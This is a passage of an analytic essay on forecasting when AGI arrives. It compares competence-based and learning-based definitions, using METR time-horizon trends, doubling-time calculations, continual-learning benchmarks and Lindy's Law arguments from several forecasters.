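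Reed also doubts that companies can simulate what is missing. A simulator needs a way to measure success, and even in programming, success is hard to judge automatically. He notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass automatic grading on a well-known programming benchmark. In business, success depends on what customers want, and customers may not know what they want until somebody offers them a product.

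He applies the same reasoning to the search for a human-like learner. He thinks automated researchers could not tell which of two learning methods is better without a wide range of real problems. This challenges the competence-first route more directly than Patel's objection does, but it assumes the researchers have no access to such problems. AI companies could test the methods on the work of their many customers and thousands of employees. They would have to persuade people to share the data and wait for results, as in the six-month trials, which would delay the discovery but not prevent it.

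Reed's argument is stronger about what happens after the discovery. Let c be the time it takes to find out how one attempt at a task turned out, and r the number of rounds of attempts that have to follow each other because each builds on the last. However many copies take part, learning the task takes at least

r × c

A telephone adviser who learns within a day whether a customer's problem is solved can go through 20 rounds in 20 days. A trial lawyer might have to wait 18 months for a verdict. A thousand copies of an AI lawyer could work on a thousand cases at once, so the company would learn far more from one round than a person does from one case. But two rounds would still take three years if the second had to build on the first. An orchard manager who needs to see five harvests would take five years.

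Suppose a good learner appears at the start of 2030. It could be a competent telephone adviser within weeks and, if it also had a capable robot body, a competent orchard manager in 2035. Under a competence definition that requires just over half of all work, AGI might arrive within a year or two of the learner. If the definition requires nearly all work, the date depends on the jobs that take longest to learn. Five years is not a strict minimum for the orchard job, because the learner could read what people have already recorded and learn from experience only what they never wrote down. It could also find a faster sign that a method works.

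If the competence definition is met first, the wait for a system that meets the learning definition depends mainly on how fast research goes. If the learning definition is met first, the wait for competence depends mainly on how quickly the rest of the world produces results, and more computing does little to shorten it.

### How much is definition and how much is belief

In the exchange between Patel and Kokotajlo, disagreement about the pace of research affected the forecast dates as much as the choice of milestone did. Patel's dates for AI that can do taxes and AI that learns like a human were four years apart. Patel's and Kokotajlo's dates for human-like learning were also four years apart.

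The strictness of the competence definition matters just as much. Metaculus users' forecasts for the two AGI questions are about four years apart, though both questions mainly test competence. So two people who forecast "AGI by 2028" and "AGI by 2032" may agree entirely about AI progress but have different lists of tasks in mind.

The forecasts from the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts differ by more than twenty years. A stricter definition could explain the whole gap only if AI took decades longer to master nearly all other professions than to master AI research. Someone who accepts Reed's argument might expect such a delay. Kokotajlo doesn't, because he thinks automated researchers would soon master the other professions. The two groups probably also disagree about how close AI is to automating research, and agreeing on a definition wouldn't settle that.

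The autumn of 2026 provided a cleaner case, because the milestone stayed the same and forecasters disagreed about progress, not about the meaning of AGI. In August Kokotajlo gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Three months later, after METR's report, he and his colleagues thought it would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland and colleagues explain that the speed-up due to AI was about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Zvi Mowshowitz read the same report and put the chance of it arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, trusts data on everyday work more than benchmarks. He notes that the length of real research tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than such forecasts implied.

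How much the definition affects a forecast also depends on whether the forecaster thinks knowledge work requires learning on the job. In December 2025 Patel described AGI both as able to automate 95 per cent of knowledge work, a competence definition, and as human-like minds that merge what they learn, a learning definition. He expected it within a decade or two under either definition, because he thinks no system can do 95 per cent of the work without learning on the job. Mowshowitz thinks most office work is routine enough to train for in advance, so he could consistently expect a system to pass a 95 per cent test years before any system learns like a person.

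## Which of the two dates is easier to forecast

Forecasting when car batteries will cost half as much as they do now is fairly easy. People will agree on when it has happened because batteries have a price. Price records go back years and show a fairly steady fall, and the milestone is itself a price, so we know where it falls on the chart. We should trust a date for AGI only if the same four conditions hold: people agree on how to tell that AGI has arrived, a measured series leads towards it, that series has a stable trend, and we know which point on the series corresponds to AGI.

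Neither definition of AGI passes all four. Competence does much better on the series and the trend, mainly because of METR.

### From 16 hours to a month

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates each model by the length of task it can handle, where length means the time a human expert needs. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length at which it should succeed half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR times people on a set of tasks, runs each model about eight times on every task, and fits a curve to the results. One can write the curve as

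P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50 per cent horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains why this was an advance. Models usually master a benchmark soon after it appears, and their scores on it can't be compared with scores on its harder replacement, so no long trend line can be drawn. Measuring tasks by how long they take people puts easy and hard tests on one scale, so METR could chart models from GPT-2, which barely managed a coherent paragraph, to those that write complex programs in one go.

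Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. With a revised set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period and 89 days since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

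In spring 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. Suppose that the milestone is a task that takes a person a working month, or 167 hours. The horizon then has to double

log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 times

A higher standard of reliability may be fairer, because an employee who failed at half her assignments would not keep her job. At 80 per cent reliability, the same model's horizon is only about 3 hours, which leaves 5.8 doublings.

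| Doubling time | From 16 hours, at 50 per cent success | From 3 hours, at 80 per cent success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 17 months |
| Four months | 13.5 months | 23 months |
| 196 days | 22 months | 37 months |

Counting from early 2026, the lower standard gives dates between about the start of 2027 and early 2028, and the higher one between summer 2027 and spring 2029. (Naam reads the 80 per cent horizon on METR's chart as 4 hours, which would make the higher standard's dates one to three months earlier.) On a curve that passes through both horizons, the model would already succeed at about one in eight month-long tasks, but it would be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of about four minutes. So the date on which AI "can do a month's work" depends heavily on how often it has to succeed.

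Naam also reports a newer estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the research group 80,000 Hours. Todd used Anthropic's internal index of its models' capability to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours by November 2026. The 2.3 doublings remaining from 35 hours would take until August 2027 at four months each, a few months later than the date calculated from 16 hours.

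### How firm the trend is

METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using in spring 2026, so even the starting point is doubtful. To find the limit of a model's ability, testers need tasks that it fails, and by then few were left. Lee points out that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. That is a range of 3.7 doublings, more than it takes to get from 16 hours to a month. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein, who works at METR. The estimates of how long the tasks take people are also uncertain. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the revised set, and the times for the rest are estimates.

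Multiplying a task's human time by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty for an AI either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By Lee's figures, the best models crossed most of this easy range from GPT-4 to o1. This may explain some of the rapid growth during 2024, which is a reason to prefer the slower rows of the table.

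There is also a reason to prefer faster ones. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that AI help accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up at Anthropic, which could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. If horizons everywhere grew faster in the same proportion, the 13.5 months in the table would fall to between 4.5 and 10. A forecaster who extends the line assumes that the speed-up will not spread or grow.

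METR updated its chart on November 20, 2026, with longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks requiring judgment, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One would expect these results if the trend depends on RLVR, which needs answers that a program can check.

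In December 2025, Patel made this point about the causes of the trend. In pretraining, the average prediction error falls very smoothly as developers add computing, over many orders of magnitude. He called this "almost as predictable as a physical law of the universe" and accused people of using the prestige of pretraining to justify optimism about RLVR, for which there is "no well fit publicly known trend". He cited the philosopher Toby Ord, who had pieced together OpenAI's published charts for its o-series reasoning models and estimated that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more computing to produce an improvement like the one between successive numbered GPT models. If that computing grew fourfold a year, a millionfold increase would take ten years.

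Ord's estimate looks too pessimistic as a guide to overall progress, since time horizons kept rising quickly through 2026. But his charts covered only a few models, and the later gains may have come from better training tasks or from pretraining. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed, so they can't tell whether the causes of METR's trend are running out.

Pretraining figures have become a little more public. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #197* that OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as a measure of progress. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the average prediction error. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. These figures may predict the next model's perplexity very well, but nobody knows what perplexity a model would need to do an accountant's job competently.

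### From the score to the milestone

METR's chart has the same problem in a milder form. If the 50 per cent horizon reaches 167 hours in 2027, the forecast of the score will have been right, but we will not know what share of paid work AI can do, and no point on the chart corresponds to "most economically valuable work".

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) noted that models were improving very quickly but could not reliably handle even low-skilled computer work such as remote executive assistance. Older benchmarks were also poor guides to practical usefulness. By 2018, according to Second Thoughts, language models beat people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most purposes. Second Thoughts therefore rejects the common reading of METR's trend as evidence that AI will replace most workers within five years.

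Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences between METR's tasks and real work that METR had already acknowledged. A computer scores every task, the model works alone, few tasks require it to economise on a scarce resource, and mistakes rarely have severe consequences. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, because a model that could not write a program in a quiet test environment would not manage it in a busy office. Failure on these tasks can therefore show that a model is not ready for such work, though success is much weaker evidence that it is ready.

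METR's tasks need little knowledge of a particular firm, which is the most important difference for the dispute over learning. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, and Naam says that a specialist who knows the field may be up to ten times as fast. A 16-hour task on METR's scale could therefore take about an hour and a half for the employee who usually does it. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, so a month-long horizon measured by that employee's time would arrive between 10 and 21 months later than the table shows.

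Naam's own estimates for real work are lower still. He calculates that agents at OpenAI reach 80 per cent success on tasks of about 16 minutes, after allowing for unclear requests and faulty tools. His figure for Google is about 9 minutes. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark overstate these task lengths by factors of 33 and 41.

If real work followed the same trend, this gap would only cause a delay. Naam acknowledges that even a hundredfold gap is less than seven doublings, but he finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon fell further behind METR's trend between June and October 2026. The company's own figures look better at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents were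 therefore better at the longer tasks in October than they had been in March at tasks half as long, so the length they could handle at this modest success rate more than doubled in seven months.

Both findings can be true, because an agent may complete many more long tasks than before and still fail one short task in five after misunderstanding a request or encountering a broken tool. In that case the reliability standard affects the speed of the trend as well as its starting point, and the second column of the table is too optimistic because it uses the same doubling times as the first. Success also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

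Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability shows how much better one model is than another. Unlike a degree on a thermometer, which always marks the same increase in warmth, a point on a benchmark or a doubling of a time horizon doesn't correspond to a fixed increase in capability. People can still extend METR's line, but they can't read a distance to AGI off it.

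Patel's changes of mind illustrate the difficulty. He says that if he had seen Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. Models have since acquired the abilities he once thought sufficient, such as general understanding, learning from a few examples and reasoning, but have not automated that much work. He therefore thinks some "goal post shifting is justified", and expects to do more of it. He predicts that by 2030 AI companies will have made significant progress on continual learning and will earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and that he will say AGI also needs some further ability.

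This is honest, but it also suggests a problem with his definition. Patel's milestone, the automation of 95 per cent of knowledge work, stays the same, but he revises his view of which abilities would achieve it, so he has no fixed target on any measure of ability. The same could happen to the learning definition. A system might learn as quickly as a person in every available test and still be a poor employee, and people would then look for another missing ability.

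Patel prefers to look at revenue. He argues that people would spend trillions of dollars a year on AI that matched human workers, because knowledge workers earn tens of trillions. Revenue has the same advantages as battery prices, since accountants measure it and public companies have to report it. But competition might make AI labour so cheap that it could replace most office workers while bringing in far less than those workers earned.

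METR has proposed another measure, which directly compares AI with people. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a human achieve the same improvement for the same money. The AI is cheaper below this budget and the human is cheaper above it. METR tested this on a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model, in which each 1 per cent improvement had cost roughly $2,500 of human labour. The expenditure horizons of six AI models ranged from $0 to $3,300. By this measure, an AI could replace the staff of a $50,000 project once its horizon reached that amount. However, the trial covered one unusual project, and a forecast of AGI would need such figures for most kinds of work.

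### Dating a discovery

People could at least agree on how to test whether a system meets the learning definition. An employer can give the system and several novices the same unfamiliar job and compare them after six months. A human-like learner would therefore be recognized at least half a year late, but that delay matters little for a forecast of decades.

The problem is the lack of a series. Lenton and Asawa's benchmarks, which compare systems with and without their accumulated experience, both date from 2026. The long-term memory part of the test by Hendrycks and colleagues offers two scores, both zero. Without a trend, a forecaster may have to treat the human-like learner as a discovery that could come in any year. If the chance is 7 per cent a year, the chance that nobody has made the discovery after t years is

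0.93^t

If the chance of the discovery is 7 per cent each year, the median forecast is a little under ten years. But there is a 10 per cent chance that it comes within a year and a half, and a 10 per cent chance that it takes more than 32 years, so the 80 per cent range is about 30 years wide. If the next five years pass without success and the yearly chance is still 7 per cent, the range will be just as wide and the median will again be almost ten years away. The 7 per cent is also only a guess, and at 14 per cent the median would be less than five years.

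The commenter Nathan pointed to this difficulty in his reply to Patel. He thinks developers should build on what models already do well, and he described the interest in continual learning as "trying to predict when a scientific breakthrough will come" instead of preparing for changes that are already certain.

Patel expects continual learning to be solved gradually rather than in a single breakthrough. In June 2025 he wrote that companies have every reason to release new methods quickly, so he expected a "broken early version" long before anything that learns like a person, and "lots of heads up" before the problem was fully solved. In December he compared continual learning to in-context learning. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that in-context learning was powerful, but years of work on comprehension and longer inputs followed, and there is still more to do.

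This seems more realistic than a constant yearly chance, and the memory and "dreaming" products of 2026 could well be the flawed early versions. But it is hard to tell from early versions how much work is left. Someone who saw GPT-3 in 2020 could have predicted that in-context learning would improve, but not the year in which a model would be able to use a whole book. Patel expects plenty of warning, yet even he allowed a wide range of 5 to 10 years after the first crude version.

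Customers may also notice progress very late. A reader of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, imagined an assistant that learns 100 times more slowly than a person. Its employer would have to show it a task 500 to 1,000 times instead of 5 or 10, and nobody would put up with that. An assistant 20 times slower than a person would be much better but still unusable. Sales might therefore stay low through most of the progress and then rise steeply. Patel expects the value of models to jump in this way, even if the technology improves gradually, as he also expects.

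A good test of learning would detect this hidden progress. Testers could measure k, the multiple of human experience that a model needs, for each new generation of models. They could also recover part of the earlier trend by testing older models that are still available, as METR did when it charted models back to GPT-2. Suppose k is 600 in the first year and 300 in the second. Falling from 600 to 2 takes about 8.2 halvings, so at this rate the system would meet the learning definition after about eight years. If k halved every four months, it would take less than three years.

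On this series, the milestone would be a k of about 2, which means human-like learning by definition, but there is no record of progress towards it so far. METR's chart provides some record of progress for the competence definition, but no number of hours on it means "most paid work". The learning definition also requires a low k for nearly every task, and a model may have a k of 1 for a new notation and of several hundred for driving. The skills the model learns most slowly would therefore decide the date, and those skills also take the longest to test.

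### If AGI needs a new paradigm

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander argues that needing a new paradigm, meaning a fundamentally different approach, would not imply a long wait for AGI. He accepts for the sake of argument that language models cannot become AGI, as some people who expect a long wait believe. He relies on Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. The transformer dates from 2017, so he expects the next advance of that size in about nine years. An advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, should take about sixteen. He gives the first a 25 per cent chance of arriving within three years and the second a 25 per cent chance within five, which is about as soon as people who think language models can become AGI expect it to arrive.

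His numbers match a simple formula. If something has lasted a years and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will last at least t more years is

a / (a + t)

With a at 9, this probability is one half when t is 9 and three-quarters when t is 3, so there is a 25 per cent chance of a new paradigm within three years. The formula also gives a 10 per cent chance that the next paradigm comes within one year and a 10 per cent chance that it takes more than 81. Alexander's argument is therefore a good answer to anyone who feels safe because AGI needs a new idea, but it is an even vaguer way to date AGI than the constant 7 per cent.

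The estimate also depends on which past advance one chooses. Alexander's list of landmarks includes step-by-step reasoning in 2024, which would give a median of two years, and the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, which would give 59. And the next paradigm might solve some problem other than learning.

Alexander answers two objections. The first is that easy discoveries may run out, but he thinks the growing number of researchers in a field usually offsets this. The second is that a new method needs time to develop, as the transformer did in the five years before ChatGPT. He says that most of those years went into building larger models, and that the computing for a new method now exists. The claim about computing is plausible, though chips and software designed around transformers may work poorly with a different method.

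He recommends forecasting from the current trend in any case. AI companies won't risk a new paradigm while larger language models keep getting better. If larger models stop getting better, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies try ideas they already have, and then he expects progress to continue from the same point at the same rate.

One reader agreed that companies would not fully commit to the search until scaling hit a wall. Continued success on METR's chart could therefore delay AGI under the learning definition by making a human-like learner less urgent. Another reader suspected that economics holds back continual learning more than technical difficulty does. Developers replace their models every few months, so a company that had taught its own copy would have to start again with each new version. If that is right, the date depends partly on when developers decide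 that the product is worth selling, which neither Lindy's Law nor a yearly chance of discovery can predict.

A third reader objected that competence and the ability to learn are "completely separate axes", and that models had become much more competent but no better at learning. The claim about learning is too strong, since in-context learning has improved. But the distinction is a problem for Alexander's advice here, because the current trend is a trend in competence. Extending it gives a date for human-like learning only if competence leads to such learning, for example through automated research. Otherwise it gives a date only for competence.

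### Why measurement is only part of the difference

Competence is easier to forecast in large part because it is easier to measure, and a few years of reliable values for k would considerably improve forecasts of the learning date. But better measurement would not remove the whole difference. If METR had measured k since 2019 as carefully as it measured time horizons, and k had stayed near 600 the whole time, the measurements would not help anyone guess when a new method will lower it.

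The other advantage of competence is that developers know how to buy more of it. They can pay for another practice environment or another hundred experts, and a model will usually get better at the skill those teach. Some progress is therefore likely every year, as long as the money lasts. Spending more on the search for a better way to learn raises the chance of finding one, but a company can spend a billion dollars and find nothing. This difference matters less if Patel is right that learning will also improve in small steps.

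For the next year or two, then, a forecaster can say more about competence than about learning, if the forecast is of a score. How much this helps in forecasting AGI depends on θ, the share of work that AI must be able to do. If some jobs require a human-like learner and θ is high enough to include them, the competence date can't come before the learning date. Suppose a forecaster is certain that developers will have trained models for every other job by 2030, and thinks that from the start of 2027 there is a 7 per cent chance each year that someone discovers a human-like learner. Her median date for AI that can do all the work is the middle of 2036, with the same three-decade range as for the learner. If the other jobs make up 60 per cent of the work and her definition of AGI requires only a majority, her date is 2030.
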